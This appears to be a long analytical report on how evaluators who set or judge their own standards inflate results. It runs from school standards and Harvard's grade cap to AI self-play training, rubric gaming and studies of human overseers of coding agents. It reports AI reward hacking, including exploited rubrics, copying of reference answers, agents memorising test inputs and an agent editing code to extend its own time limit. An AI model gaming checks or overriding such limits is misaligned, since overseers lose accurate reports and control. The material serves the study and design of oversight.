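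An employer could avoid this confusion by keeping a dated copy of each overseer's criteria. Whenever Ines changes hers, the employer can score some of her old jobs under the new criteria and some of her new jobs under the old ones. If her match rate rises from 70% to 85% but the new jobs still score 70% under the old criteria, the agent hasn't improved.

NCES has published preliminary results for 2024 and planned to release the full study later in 2026. In grade 4 reading, 3 states' standards were below NAEP Basic, 46 were at Basic and 2 were at Proficient. Oklahoma and Wisconsin each had two standards at the Proficient level in 2022 and none in the 2024 figures. Both states had lowered their pass marks, so this drop was to be expected, but the preliminary method is cruder than the one used in the full study. Last time, at least one result changed for 11 states between the preliminary and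 final versions.

### University grades and what graders gain

University grades resemble declared expectations less closely. A professor usually decides on a grade after seeing the work, and nobody scores professors by how many As they give. But professors control the standard, know more about the work than outsiders do, and may gain from being lenient. Students choose their courses and rate their teachers, and universities use those ratings in decisions about jobs and promotions.

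Some of the best evidence that strict grading lowers teachers' ratings comes from Wellesley College in Massachusetts. In 2004 the college capped average grades in introductory and intermediate courses at a B+. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared departments that had to lower their grades, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, with science and economics departments that already graded more strictly. Grades in the affected departments fell by about a sixth of a letter grade, Rathod reported in The Wellesley News, the student newspaper. The newspaper also reported that students' ratings of their professors fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale.

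The rule affected only some departments, so the fall in ratings is unlikely to reflect a college-wide change. But the fall was small, and students may have been reacting to an unpopular rule as well as to their own grades.

*The impact of grade ceilings on student grades and course evaluations* (Gorry, 2017) studied ceilings of 2.8 and 3.2 on average grades. The 2.8 ceiling, a little above a B-minus, lowered course evaluations significantly, led more students to withdraw, and increased the number of low grades. With the 3.2 ceiling, teachers mainly gave Bs instead of As.

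Harvard's own analysis found a weaker link. *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025) reports that grades predicted course evaluations only slightly and that workload didn't predict them at all. This may understate how much strict grading lowers evaluations, because a comparison across courses can't easily separate strict grading from good teaching. But professors believed their ratings depended on grades and workload, and about half of those surveyed said they couldn't award the grades students had earned. If Ines thinks demanding targets will damage her career, she has a reason to set easy ones even if she's wrong.

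Professors also compete for students. A department with more students gets more teaching jobs for its graduate students and may be able to hire more professors. A professor who lowers the share of As risks losing students to colleagues who don't. One professor surveyed called the result "a race to the bottom". Overseers ranked against each other by match rate would have a similar problem.

### Harvard's rising share of As

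The share of A grades at Harvard College rose from 24% in 2005 to 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to Claybaugh. The university's guidelines reserve an A for work of "extraordinary distinction".

Better work could explain part of the increase. Students reported spending 6.30 hours a week outside class on each course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015. Harvard has no equivalent of NAEP, so nobody can say what grade a typical essay from 2025 would have received in 2005. But grades also jumped during the year of remote teaching, when many professors relaxed their requirements, and it's hard to believe that students became much better that year.

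The share of As then fell to 53.4% in autumn 2025, according to Fox News, which cited the student newspaper. Claybaugh's report had come out that October, and no cap on As was in force. Students probably didn't become much worse in a few months, so many As must have depended on how strictly professors marked or how hard they made their exams.

### The cap on A grades

In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted by 458 to 201 to limit As to 20% of the undergraduates in a course, plus four more. As Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* explains, the limit takes effect in autumn 2027 and doesn't apply to A-minuses. For a course with *n* students:

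maximum number of As = 0.2*n* + 4

Under the cap, a class of 10 can have 6 As, and a class of 100 can have 24. Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading estimated in *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) that As would make up about 34% of grades overall, so the cap is much looser than "20%" suggests. A course can avoid the cap by grading students only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

The faculty also voted to award internal honours by average percentile rank instead of average grade. A student's percentile rank in a course depends on how many classmates did worse. If 20 students in a class of 100 get an A and everyone else gets an A-minus, the A-minus students are at about the 40th percentile. If 70 get an A, the A-minus students are at about the 15th. A professor therefore can't raise every student's rank by giving nearly everyone the same grade.

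The obvious objection to a cap is that the share of excellent work can change from year to year. If 24 students in a class of 100 deserve an A one year and 40 deserve one the next, the professor can still give only 24 each year. The subcommittee answered that an A is supposed to recognise distinction, which is relative, while lower grades recognise mastery, which everyone can achieve. If students improved, this would "merely raise the bar" for an A.

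That answer is consistent, but an employer who sees the same share of As in 2028 and 2035 cannot tell from that share whether Harvard students got better. The cap also treats two classes of 100 alike even if one attracts much stronger students. The subcommittee recognised this and proposed letting an easier course transfer some of its As to a harder one on a similar subject.

Some professors feared that the cap would also discourage students from helping each other. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* quotes the classicist Richard Thomas, who objected to a "baked-in and imposed outcome" in small classes. The extra four As weaken his objection, since 8 students in a class of 20 can still get As. In a student survey that February, 85% of respondents rejected the cap.

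The subcommittee also denies that professors would have to mark down nearly perfect work. In *Key Points for Deliberation* (2026), it says that a student who averages 97% shouldn't get an A-minus, and that courses should be hard enough to separate excellent students from very good ones. Harder courses would be an improvement, but the cap doesn't require them. A professor could keep an easy exam and give A's to the students who make the fewest careless mistakes.

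### What earlier limits achieved

Other universities tried to bring grades down before Harvard did, and Claybaugh describes several failures. Yale circulated data on grades, but grades stayed high. Cornell and Dartmouth printed each course's median grade on students' transcripts, hoping that students would choose harder courses, but only the most dedicated did. Princeton and Wellesley imposed limits on grades, and Claybaugh says both faculties voted to remove them within ten years.

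Wellesley's limit seems to have lasted slightly longer. In December 2014, ten years after it began, the Los Angeles Times' *The toughest fight on campus might be against grade inflation* (2014) described calls to eliminate the policy, which suggests it was still in force. Graduate schools had continued to admit Wellesley students at about the same rate, though it wasn't known whether students got into the schools they most wanted. According to Inside Higher Ed, the policy lowered grades mainly at the top of the scale but was less effective at changing how students behaved.

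Limits can reduce high grades while they last, but the people they restrict may eventually get rid of them. Harvard's subcommittee hopes its version will last longer because it leaves A-minuses uncapped and applies to every department. The faculty will review it after three years.

### External yardsticks and forced distributions

NAEP is an external measure because states can't choose what it tests or how it scores pupils. Harvard's cap is a forced distribution, which limits how many students can get the top grade. Both make leniency less useful, but they give an employer different information.

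Suppose Ines's and Karl's agents both improve by 10 points on a common set of jobs. An external yardstick shows the improvement, and the employer can credit both overseers or raise what it expects of both. If the employer instead uses a forced distribution, such as giving a top rating to one agent in five, the number of top ratings stays the same and the improvement is hidden. But a forced distribution doesn't require a common test, which may not exist if one agent reviews contracts and another writes code.

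An employer could also easily apply a forced distribution to the wrong measure. If it gave bonuses to the fifth of overseers with the highest match rates, those with the easiest targets would still win. Each overseer would have a stronger reason to set easier targets than the others, because a high match rate would no longer be enough to earn a bonus. Harvard's cap avoids this problem by limiting how many As a lenient professor can give.

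For match rates, it would make more sense to limit how often anyone can call an expectation demanding. A reviewer might have to sort declared expectations by difficulty and put at most a fifth in the top group. Ines would then get little credit for meeting easy expectations, however often she met them. But if every overseer started setting harder targets, most would get no credit for the change.

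The common test is probably the better choice wherever the work is similar enough, but it has to stay separate from the work it measures. When schools concentrate on one test, scores on it can rise without much improvement elsewhere, and the same could happen if developers trained agents on the common jobs. The employer should keep those jobs private and replace them regularly. It would need only a few, much as NAEP tests only a sample of each state's pupils, and could mix them into each overseer's ordinary work without saying which ones they are.

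## Training experiments: AI systems that write their own tasks, tests and grading criteria

A model eventually masters a fixed set of training tasks, so some developers have models write their own. One AI system sets the tasks, another attempts them, and the developer decides how to reward the setter. This setup resembles an AI orchestrator scored on its own expectations more closely than anything in the records of managers or teachers does.

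### How self-play training works

In self-play training, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. One language model often plays both roles, with different instructions for each. Software scores the outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and developers call the scores rewards.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way without a set of human-written problems. The proposer wrote a short Python program and an input, and Python ran the program to get the correct output. The solver then had to either predict that output or find an input that would produce it. In other tasks, the solver had to write a program that fitted a set of examples. It earned 1 point for a correct answer. Training raised one coding model's average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4.

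Python supplied the answers, so the proposer couldn't gain by misstating them, but it could still choose how hard the tasks were. The model started with only one example, a program that returned its input unchanged. If the proposer earned a point whenever the solver succeeded, it could score highly by continuing to write programs like that one.

Suppose the system writes eight tasks. The solver always gets two of them right and gets each of the other six right half the time. If the reward for each task is the solver's success rate, the average reward is 0.625. The two trivial tasks score 0.375 above the average and the others score 0.125 below it, so training makes trivial tasks more likely in the next batch.

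Rewarding the proposer when the solver fails has the opposite flaw. A proposer could ask the solver to reverse a scrambling function that cryptographers designed to be irreversible. The proposer would earn the maximum reward every time, and the solver would learn nothing.

### Choosing a reward for difficulty

Zhao and colleagues let the solver attempt each task several times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, then:

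proposer reward = 0, if *s* is 0 or 1

proposer reward = 1 − *s*, otherwise

The table compares this formula with three simpler ones. The last column is an illustration of a reward that peaks at middling difficulty.

| Success rate, *s* | Reward for success, *s* | Reward for failure, 1 − *s* | Zhao and colleagues | Middle-peaking, 4*s*(1 − *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
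| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost always fails, although they write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. With eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times.

Chance brings the formula closer to their description, because a task that the solver can do only 1% of the time will usually produce no successes in eight attempts and so earn nothing. If the true success rate is *p*, the expected reward over eight attempts is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is highest, at about 0.65, when *p* is about 26%, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver usually fails but sometimes completes.

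Giving each role its own reward also matters. If the proposer received the solver's reward as well, its total for a task with a success rate *s* between 0 and 1 would be (1 − *s*) + *s*, which is always 1. The total would be 1 for a task that the solver always got right, too, so the proposer would have no reason to prefer a hard task to a trivial one. Rewarding an orchestrator and its sub-agents jointly for finished work could weaken a reward for demanding criteria in the same way.

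In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) aimed for tasks that the solver gets right in one, two or three of eight attempts. After training, the share of coding tasks their model wrote that were in this range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for one solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a larger one. In a separate experiment with software bugs, the share in a similar range rose from 9.8% to 19.6%.

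A single attempt at a software bug can take tens of minutes, so Wolf and colleagues didn't run the solver during this training. They trained a small classifier to predict a task's success rate from a language model's internal activity, and used its predictions as the reward. They then checked the tasks with real attempts. The results are good evidence that a reward can change the difficulty of the tasks a model writes, although most tasks still missed the target range. A reward for success would presumably make the tasks easier instead.

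### Rewarding what the solver learns

A solver can learn much more from one task than from another with the same success rate. The most direct remedy is to train a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks and reward the proposer for the copy's improvement. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes an earlier method, SOAR, that does this but takes a lot of computing. In a reimplementation, 20 training steps took 109 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor).

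*CompassPlay* estimates the improvement instead. It calculates how training on a proposed task would change the solver, and compares this with the change that would help on a set of reference problems. The reward is higher when the directions of the two changes are closer. A run of 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours.

This reward raised average accuracy over three runs from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% on maths, compared with the reward in Absolute Zero. The maths result is less certain, because scores under the new reward had a standard deviation of almost 3 points between runs.

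Training the proposer may not matter much in either system. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the overall score fell by 1.4 points. A similar run in *CompassPlay* scored 55.0% on coding and 48.0% on maths, so the difficulty reward added about 2 points on coding and nothing on maths. But a proposer with no reward of its own also has no incentive to write easy tasks, so these small differences don't show how much harm rewarding the proposer for success would do.

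A reward for learning can also be gamed. In a theorem-proving experiment, the proposer was shown the theorem whose proof served as the reference. After 75 rounds with the learning reward, 96% of the eligible theorems it wrote were close copies of that theorem, and many changed only the names. With a difficulty reward, copying fell below 1% by round 40. Multiplying the learning reward by a measure of novelty also suppressed the copying. An employer who scores Ines's criteria by their resemblance to a model answer should therefore not show her that answer.

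Developers can also reward features of the task itself. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write and solve planning problems, such as allocating resources under constraints. The model in its problem-writing role, called the proposer, received no reward for an impossible problem. For other problems, the reward depended on whether the proposer's own code found the right answer and on the problem's structure, including how many meaningful constraints it had and how they were connected. Duplicated parts lowered the score.

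Jiang and colleagues report that this worked better than a reward based on success rates. It is a bit like having someone other than Ines weight her criteria by importance. Both approaches have the weakness that somebody has to know what makes a problem demanding, which is much easier for planning problems than for business reports.

### When self-play collapses

A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, lists "curriculum collapse" among the risks of training on self-generated tasks, which help only while they stay diverse, solvable and relevant.

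In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of reward or of training tasks matters more for preventing collapse. A proposer wrote Python programs and a solver predicted their outputs. In some runs, a filter admitted a task only if its program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a simple language with 15 operators, where every valid program has exactly one output.

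They also varied the rewards. Some solvers earned points for correct answers and others for agreement, meaning the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was always one minus the solver's success rate. They calculated that rate by comparing the solver's answers either with the true output or with whatever output the proposer had claimed.

| Solver's reward | Standard for the proposer's reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python (%) | Accuracy, simple language (%) |
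|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| Correct answers | True output | Yes | 71 | 61 |
| Agreement | True output | Yes | 67 | 63 |
| Agreement | Claimed output | Yes | 67 | 60 |
| Correct answers | True output | No | 0.2 | 50 |
| Correct answers | Claimed output | No | 0.6 | 58 |
| Agreement | True output | No | 0.2 | 38 |
| Agreement | Claimed output | No | 0.7 | 18 |

Every version learned with the filter, but in Python every version collapsed without it. A solver rewarded for agreement can score perfectly by giving the same wrong answer every time. A solver rewarded for correct answers couldn't learn either, because the tasks filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run. In the simple language, which rules out such programs, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting level.

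Giving the proposer better information, by basing its reward on true outputs, made accuracy in Python collapse faster when there was no filter and the solver was rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle into agreement.

They then let some invalid tasks through. When they admitted 20%, accuracy in Python was still 65%, but when they admitted 40%, it was 0.4%. This collapse didn't show in a broader average over several kinds of test, which was 33%, compared with 31% before training. An employer who averages Ines's results across many kinds of job could similarly miss a complete failure in one of them.

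The filter checks whether a task is well defined but not how difficult it is. A program that returns its input unchanged would pass, because it runs without errors and gives the same output twice. If a proposer were rewarded for the solver's successes, this filter wouldn't stop it from proposing such trivial tasks.

These five teams rewarded their proposers for difficulty, estimated learning or structure. None trained a proposer on solver success alone, though another team may have done so. Their experiments show that rewards change what a proposer writes and that badly defined tasks can ruin training, but they don't directly test a proposer that is rewarded when its own tasks prove easy.

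### Weak criteria and self-serving criteria

A Python script can't grade medical advice or a business report, so developers often have a language model grade them against a rubric. Language models now write many of these rubrics too.

Suppose Ines asks an agent for a price list, but her criteria don't require the prices to be correct. She may have left out that requirement to raise her match rate, in which case she benefits. Or she may have forgotten it, and the agent exploited the gap by inventing prices, and she gained nothing. The list is equally useless either way, but only the deliberate omission results from the incentive to raise a match rate.

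Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, studied weak grading criteria whose writers had no stake in the scores. They wrote 169 tasks that demand a firm conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so the honest response is to say the evidence is insufficient. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the evidence includes no trials on preventing infection. A model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", which treats a lack of trials as a zero probability. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one scored 36.

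Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. For each rubric, another model wrote an answer meant to get the highest possible score, and a judge compared it with an honest answer. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if the dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one. This happened for 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which model wrote them.

On 45 harder tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. None of the rubrics based on a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims failed on these tasks. The comparison slightly favors those rubrics, because the model that decided whether an answer was dishonest used the same list.

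The rates also depended heavily on the choice of checking model. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, three checkers produced exploitation rates of 33%, 76% and 67%. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, though the other two checkers also flagged all 15 cases that the most lenient one flagged.

Asking the rubric writers to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the rate from 67% to 49% for one model. The rate fell by less for two others, and those changes could have been chance. The rubric writers gained nothing from the scores in any version, so these failures came from poor judgement about what to ask for.

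### Credit for empty assurances

Even a sensible criterion can become easy to meet if the judge is careless. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for marks that a judge awards when the required information or action is missing. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines vary, but the judge gives it the mark anyway.

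To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned a mark during training and had another model delete whatever the criterion required. One judge still gave the mark 82.0% of the time and another 69.8%. When the model deleted only generic statements, the judges gave the mark 93.1% and 95.0% of the time. Deleting the required content therefore made some difference, but much less than it should have.

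Both judges were small, cheap models. As training with them continued, the reward rose, but the responses satisfied less of the rubric according to three stronger judges. Fan and Yoon's remedy scores separately whether a response satisfies the criterion, contains what the criterion requires and supports its claims, then uses the lowest of the three scores. Together with other changes, this raised accuracy on a set of medical questions by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary rubric training.

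Again, nobody who wrote the criteria or judged the responses gained from the empty marks. But a self-serving author could exploit the same weakness. Ines might write a criterion that looks demanding, such as "explains the risks to the customer", knowing that the judge will accept a sentence that only says risks exist. Her employer could read the whole list of criteria without noticing the problem.

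A better judge helps with careless marking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions using either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger models whether they agreed with the judge about the criteria it had newly marked as satisfied.

The share of new medical marks that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. In many of the errors, a criterion had several parts and the judge gave the mark after finding only some of them. Writing one requirement per criterion should make that mistake less likely.

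But a better judge can't enforce a criterion that the rubric leaves out. Even after training with the strong judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained version, while models grading without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Whoever wrote these rubrics had no stake in the result either.

One way to find missing criteria is to look for bad answers that satisfy the existing ones. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had one model write such answers while another revised the rubric to catch them. For example, a rubric that asked only for the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. An employer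 could test Ines's criteria this way before the work starts. This wouldn't reveal why a criterion was missing, but it would reduce the benefit of leaving one out.

### Tests written by the builder

A coding agent that writes tests for its own program can end up setting the standard it has to meet. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, examined this with three small web services. An agent, the builder, received a specification and some visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, then revised its work for up to five rounds using the results of both sets of tests.

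Sion and April measured how many of 46 faults different tests caught, after the services' authors had planted the faults in correct versions of the programs. Averaged over five runs, the builder's tests caught 85.1%. A verifier, which was a separate session of the same model that had not seen the builder's conversation or tests, wrote tests that caught 95.4%. A verifier using another company's model caught 85.1%, so on this evidence a new session was more useful than a different model, though the comparison involved only one pair of models.

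The gaps in the builder's tests were more likely oversights than attempts to make the tests easy, even though its program had to pass them. Its final programs were correct in all 15 runs, and it often failed to test features that it had built correctly. It would have passed those tests, so leaving them out gained it nothing. Sion and April gave the builder no training reward for passing, so the experiment doesn't show what such a reward would do.

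Hidden tests can check whether success on visible tests means much:

gap = share of programs that pass the visible tests − share that pass the hidden tests

Sion and April found no such gap in the web services. In a pilot with 20 short programs, the builder failed the hidden tests once, on behaviour that the specification hadn't settled. They contrast this with *SpecBench*, a benchmark of larger programming tasks, where leading agents passed the visible tests but failed hidden tests that combined several features. The gap grew with program size, and some programs had memorised the test inputs. These agents were exploiting tests that somebody else had supplied, which again is a different problem from an author choosing easy tests for its own benefit.

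Suppose Ines's agent passes her tests 95% of the time and a set of hidden tests 60% of the time. Her tests may be too easy, or the agent may have written its code just to pass them. To find out which, the employer could have a similar agent do the same jobs without seeing her tests. If the second agent also passes her tests about 95% of the time, they are probably easy. If it does much worse on her tests but about as well as the first agent on the hidden ones, the first agent was probably writing code just to pass her tests.

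Independent tests are also sometimes wrong. After correcting an error in their own software, Sion and April found that the verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. Only 0.7% of those tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release. An employer who relies on hidden tests should let Ines dispute a failure.

### From practice tasks to delegated work

The training experiments make it plausible that an orchestrator trained on its own match rate would start declaring easier acceptance criteria. Wolf and colleagues roughly doubled the share of tasks in their chosen range of difficulty, and the proposer in *CompassPlay* ended up copying its reference almost every time. Training can strengthen only what a model already produces some of the time, but this is unlikely to be much of an obstacle, since Wolf and colleagues say that models without special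 training tend to write tasks that are trivial, impossible or badly defined.

However, a proposer can choose almost any task, while an orchestrator usually starts with a user's request. If the user asks for a financial model and the orchestrator requires only that the file opens, the user may notice. The user is less likely to notice when the orchestrator splits the request into dozens of subtasks whose criteria nobody reads. The orchestrator may also have other training that discourages trivial criteria, such as rewards for honesty or for satisfying users. It is unknown how far this training would offset a reward for matches.

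The difficulty rewards don't carry over well to delegated work. An agent should meet the criterion "does not delete customer records" every time, but the formula in Absolute Zero would give an orchestrator nothing for declaring it. A criterion that the agent fails four times out of five would earn 0.8. Failures are useful in training because the solver can learn from them, but a customer wants the work done. The formula also requires several attempts at each task, and most delegated jobs run only once.

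The filtering result is easier to apply. Somebody should check that an orchestrator's criteria have a definite meaning before using the results for training. But many delegated jobs have no equivalent of Python to supply the right answer. If a language model judges the work, vague criteria and careless marking can together raise the match rate.

Under Sion and April's principle of incentive independence, whoever verifies the work should not gain from its success. They warn that a verifier rewarded for passing results "has the same incentive as the builder". An orchestrator trained on its match rate would violate this principle, because it would write the criteria and receive more reward when the work met them.

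A developer could test the incentive directly with three copies of one orchestrator. One copy would train on its match rate, another on results from tests it can't see or change, and the third would receive no extra training. All three would then delegate the same new jobs to the same agent. The developer would compare how often the agent met each copy's criteria and how often its work passed a fresh set of hidden tests. Clearer instructions should improve both figures, while easier criteria would raise only the match rate.

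## Studies of people overseeing AI agents

People who supervise agents can set a demanding expectation and still record a match on faulty work, because they may not notice that the work falls short. Experimenters can measure how often this happens by planting faults, since they then know what is wrong with the work.

### The faults that 36 programmers missed

After the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had an obvious fault that made the supplied checks fail. In the other two the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. Participants couldn't submit their work until the checks passed, and they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered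 only basic functionality.

In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero and known the code was wrong. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The table shows how much this varied by task.

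| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped people who went to more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept the first status reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
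| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident people are in the result and how thoroughly they think they checked it. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading the code or running their own examples. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the fault.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their effectiveness. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions that still contained a silent defect. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.14 for the defects people caught and 3.49 for those they missed. But these ratings mainly reflected differences between one person's tasks. Someone who generally gave high ratings was not necessarily more thorough than someone who gave low ones, so an employer couldn't use the ratings to compare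 one overseer with another.

Counting checks would not have worked much better. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks. In 23 cases the extra step was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 they examined a risk related to the task, which produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases. Participants misread that evidence in five cases, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed the defect in the other 26, and fixed two more defects by other means.

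Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect rather than checking carefully, so the difference doesn't prove that slower overseers are better. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, so skill seems to have mattered, though the groups were small.

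### What a match rate would have shown

Dissanayake and colleagues didn't calculate a match rate or ask participants to declare expectations, so what follows is an inference from their results. If every participant had declared, "The supplied checks will pass," the match rate for completed tasks would have been 100%, because nobody could hand over work until the checks passed. Yet 43 of those tasks had an unresolved silent defect.

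Suppose participants had instead declared a demanding expectation, such as "The code will meet every requirement in the brief." If an independent judge had tested the code, the match rate on the silent-defect tasks would have been about 39%. But 34 of the 43 faulty solutions would have counted as matches if participants had judged their own results and counted a match whenever their confidence was 4 or 5. A demanding expectation is therefore not enough if the overseer also decides whether the work meets it.

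An overseer who judges the results also has a reason not to look too closely, because finding a hidden fault turns a match into a miss unless there is still time to fix it. Gaube and colleagues warn similarly about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

The 39% figure probably doesn't carry over to ordinary work. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and the tasks were short. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But participants also knew that the checks were incomplete and wore eye-tracking glasses, which might have made them more careful. Nobody was paid for matches, so the experiment didn't test whether such pay would make overseers check less.

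An outcome can also match an overseer's expectation when the agent has broken a rule. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a test by the company Sakana AI of an agent that runs scientific experiments. When experiments exceeded the time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An overseer who had only set an expectation for the final result could have recorded a match.

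### Planted faults and false alarms

An employer can test overseers as these experiments did, by planting faults in some of the agents' work and recording the share that each overseer catches. This score doesn't depend on the overseer's own expectations. The method can also be used for work other than code. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an experiment with logical and factual errors planted in AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks.

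The employer needs to know both the share of faults an overseer catches and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound work the overseer rejects. Without the second rate, an overseer who rejects everything would look perfect, because they catch every fault. Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to study people who monitor machines. It combines the two rates into measures of sensitivity, which is how well the overseer can tell faulty work from sound work, and response bias, which is how readily they reject work of either kind.

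If *H* is the share of faulty work rejected (the hit rate) and *F* is the false-alarm rate, then, as Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, set out:

sensitivity, *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

response bias, *c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A *d′* of zero means the overseer rejects sound work as often as faulty work. The overseer is reluctant to reject work if *c* is positive and rejects it readily if *c* is negative.

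Suppose Ines and Karl each review the same 100 patches, 20 of which contain a planted fault.

| | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty patches rejected (of 20) | 16 | 19 |
| Sound patches rejected (of 80) | 8 | 24 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| Response bias, *c* | 0.22 | −0.56 |

Karl catches more faults than Ines mostly because he is more willing to reject patches. He is hardly any better at recognising faults. Ines makes the right decision on 88 patches and Karl on 75, but this comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Karl lets through three fewer faults than Ines and rejects 16 more sound patches, so he is the better reviewer if letting a fault through is more than about five times as bad as rejecting sound work. The employer has to judge how bad each mistake is, because the formulas don't determine that.

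Twenty faults are also too few to compare people reliably. With 16 caught out of 20, Ines's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. For Karl, the range is 75% to nearly 100%. An employer might need several times as many faults, and someone has to invent them, hide them convincingly and make sure none reaches a customer.

The choice of faults matters even more. The results above suggest that an overseer tested only on the refund error would have looked about nine times better than one tested only on the back-to-back classes. Overseers should therefore be tested on the same faults, or on faults that other people have found equally hard to catch.

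Planting faults without changing how people work is also difficult. Participants in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the rise, but one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. The extra care may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

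If an employer plants faults often, overseers might stay alert, but the test would then overstate how well they catch faults when nobody is testing them. Overseers could also learn what planted faults tend to look like and search only for those, or warn each other about them. Copying the faults from the agents' real mistakes would make this harder.

### Counting rejections

Employers could avoid this work by counting how often each overseer rejects or overrides an agent, but that wouldn't measure how well the overseer finds faults. Ines rejected 24 of the 100 patches, and somebody who rejected 24 at random would have the same count while catching only about five of the 20 faults. A count of zero may mean that the overseer isn't checking anything. Rewarding high counts would make rejecting sound work the easiest way to earn the reward, and overseers could earn a reward for low counts by approving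 everything.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show that rejections can rise while oversight gets worse. They had five language models review restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's criteria. The models could always see the evidence needed to spot the error. The researchers varied the length and detail of an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work.

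Together, the reviewers caught 99.3% of the errors with no account and 100% with the most detailed one. But the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible reviewer wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect recommendations, its overall rejection rate would have risen from roughly 79% to 98%. Someone watching only that rate might have thought the model was catching more errors, when almost all of the extra rejections were mistakes.

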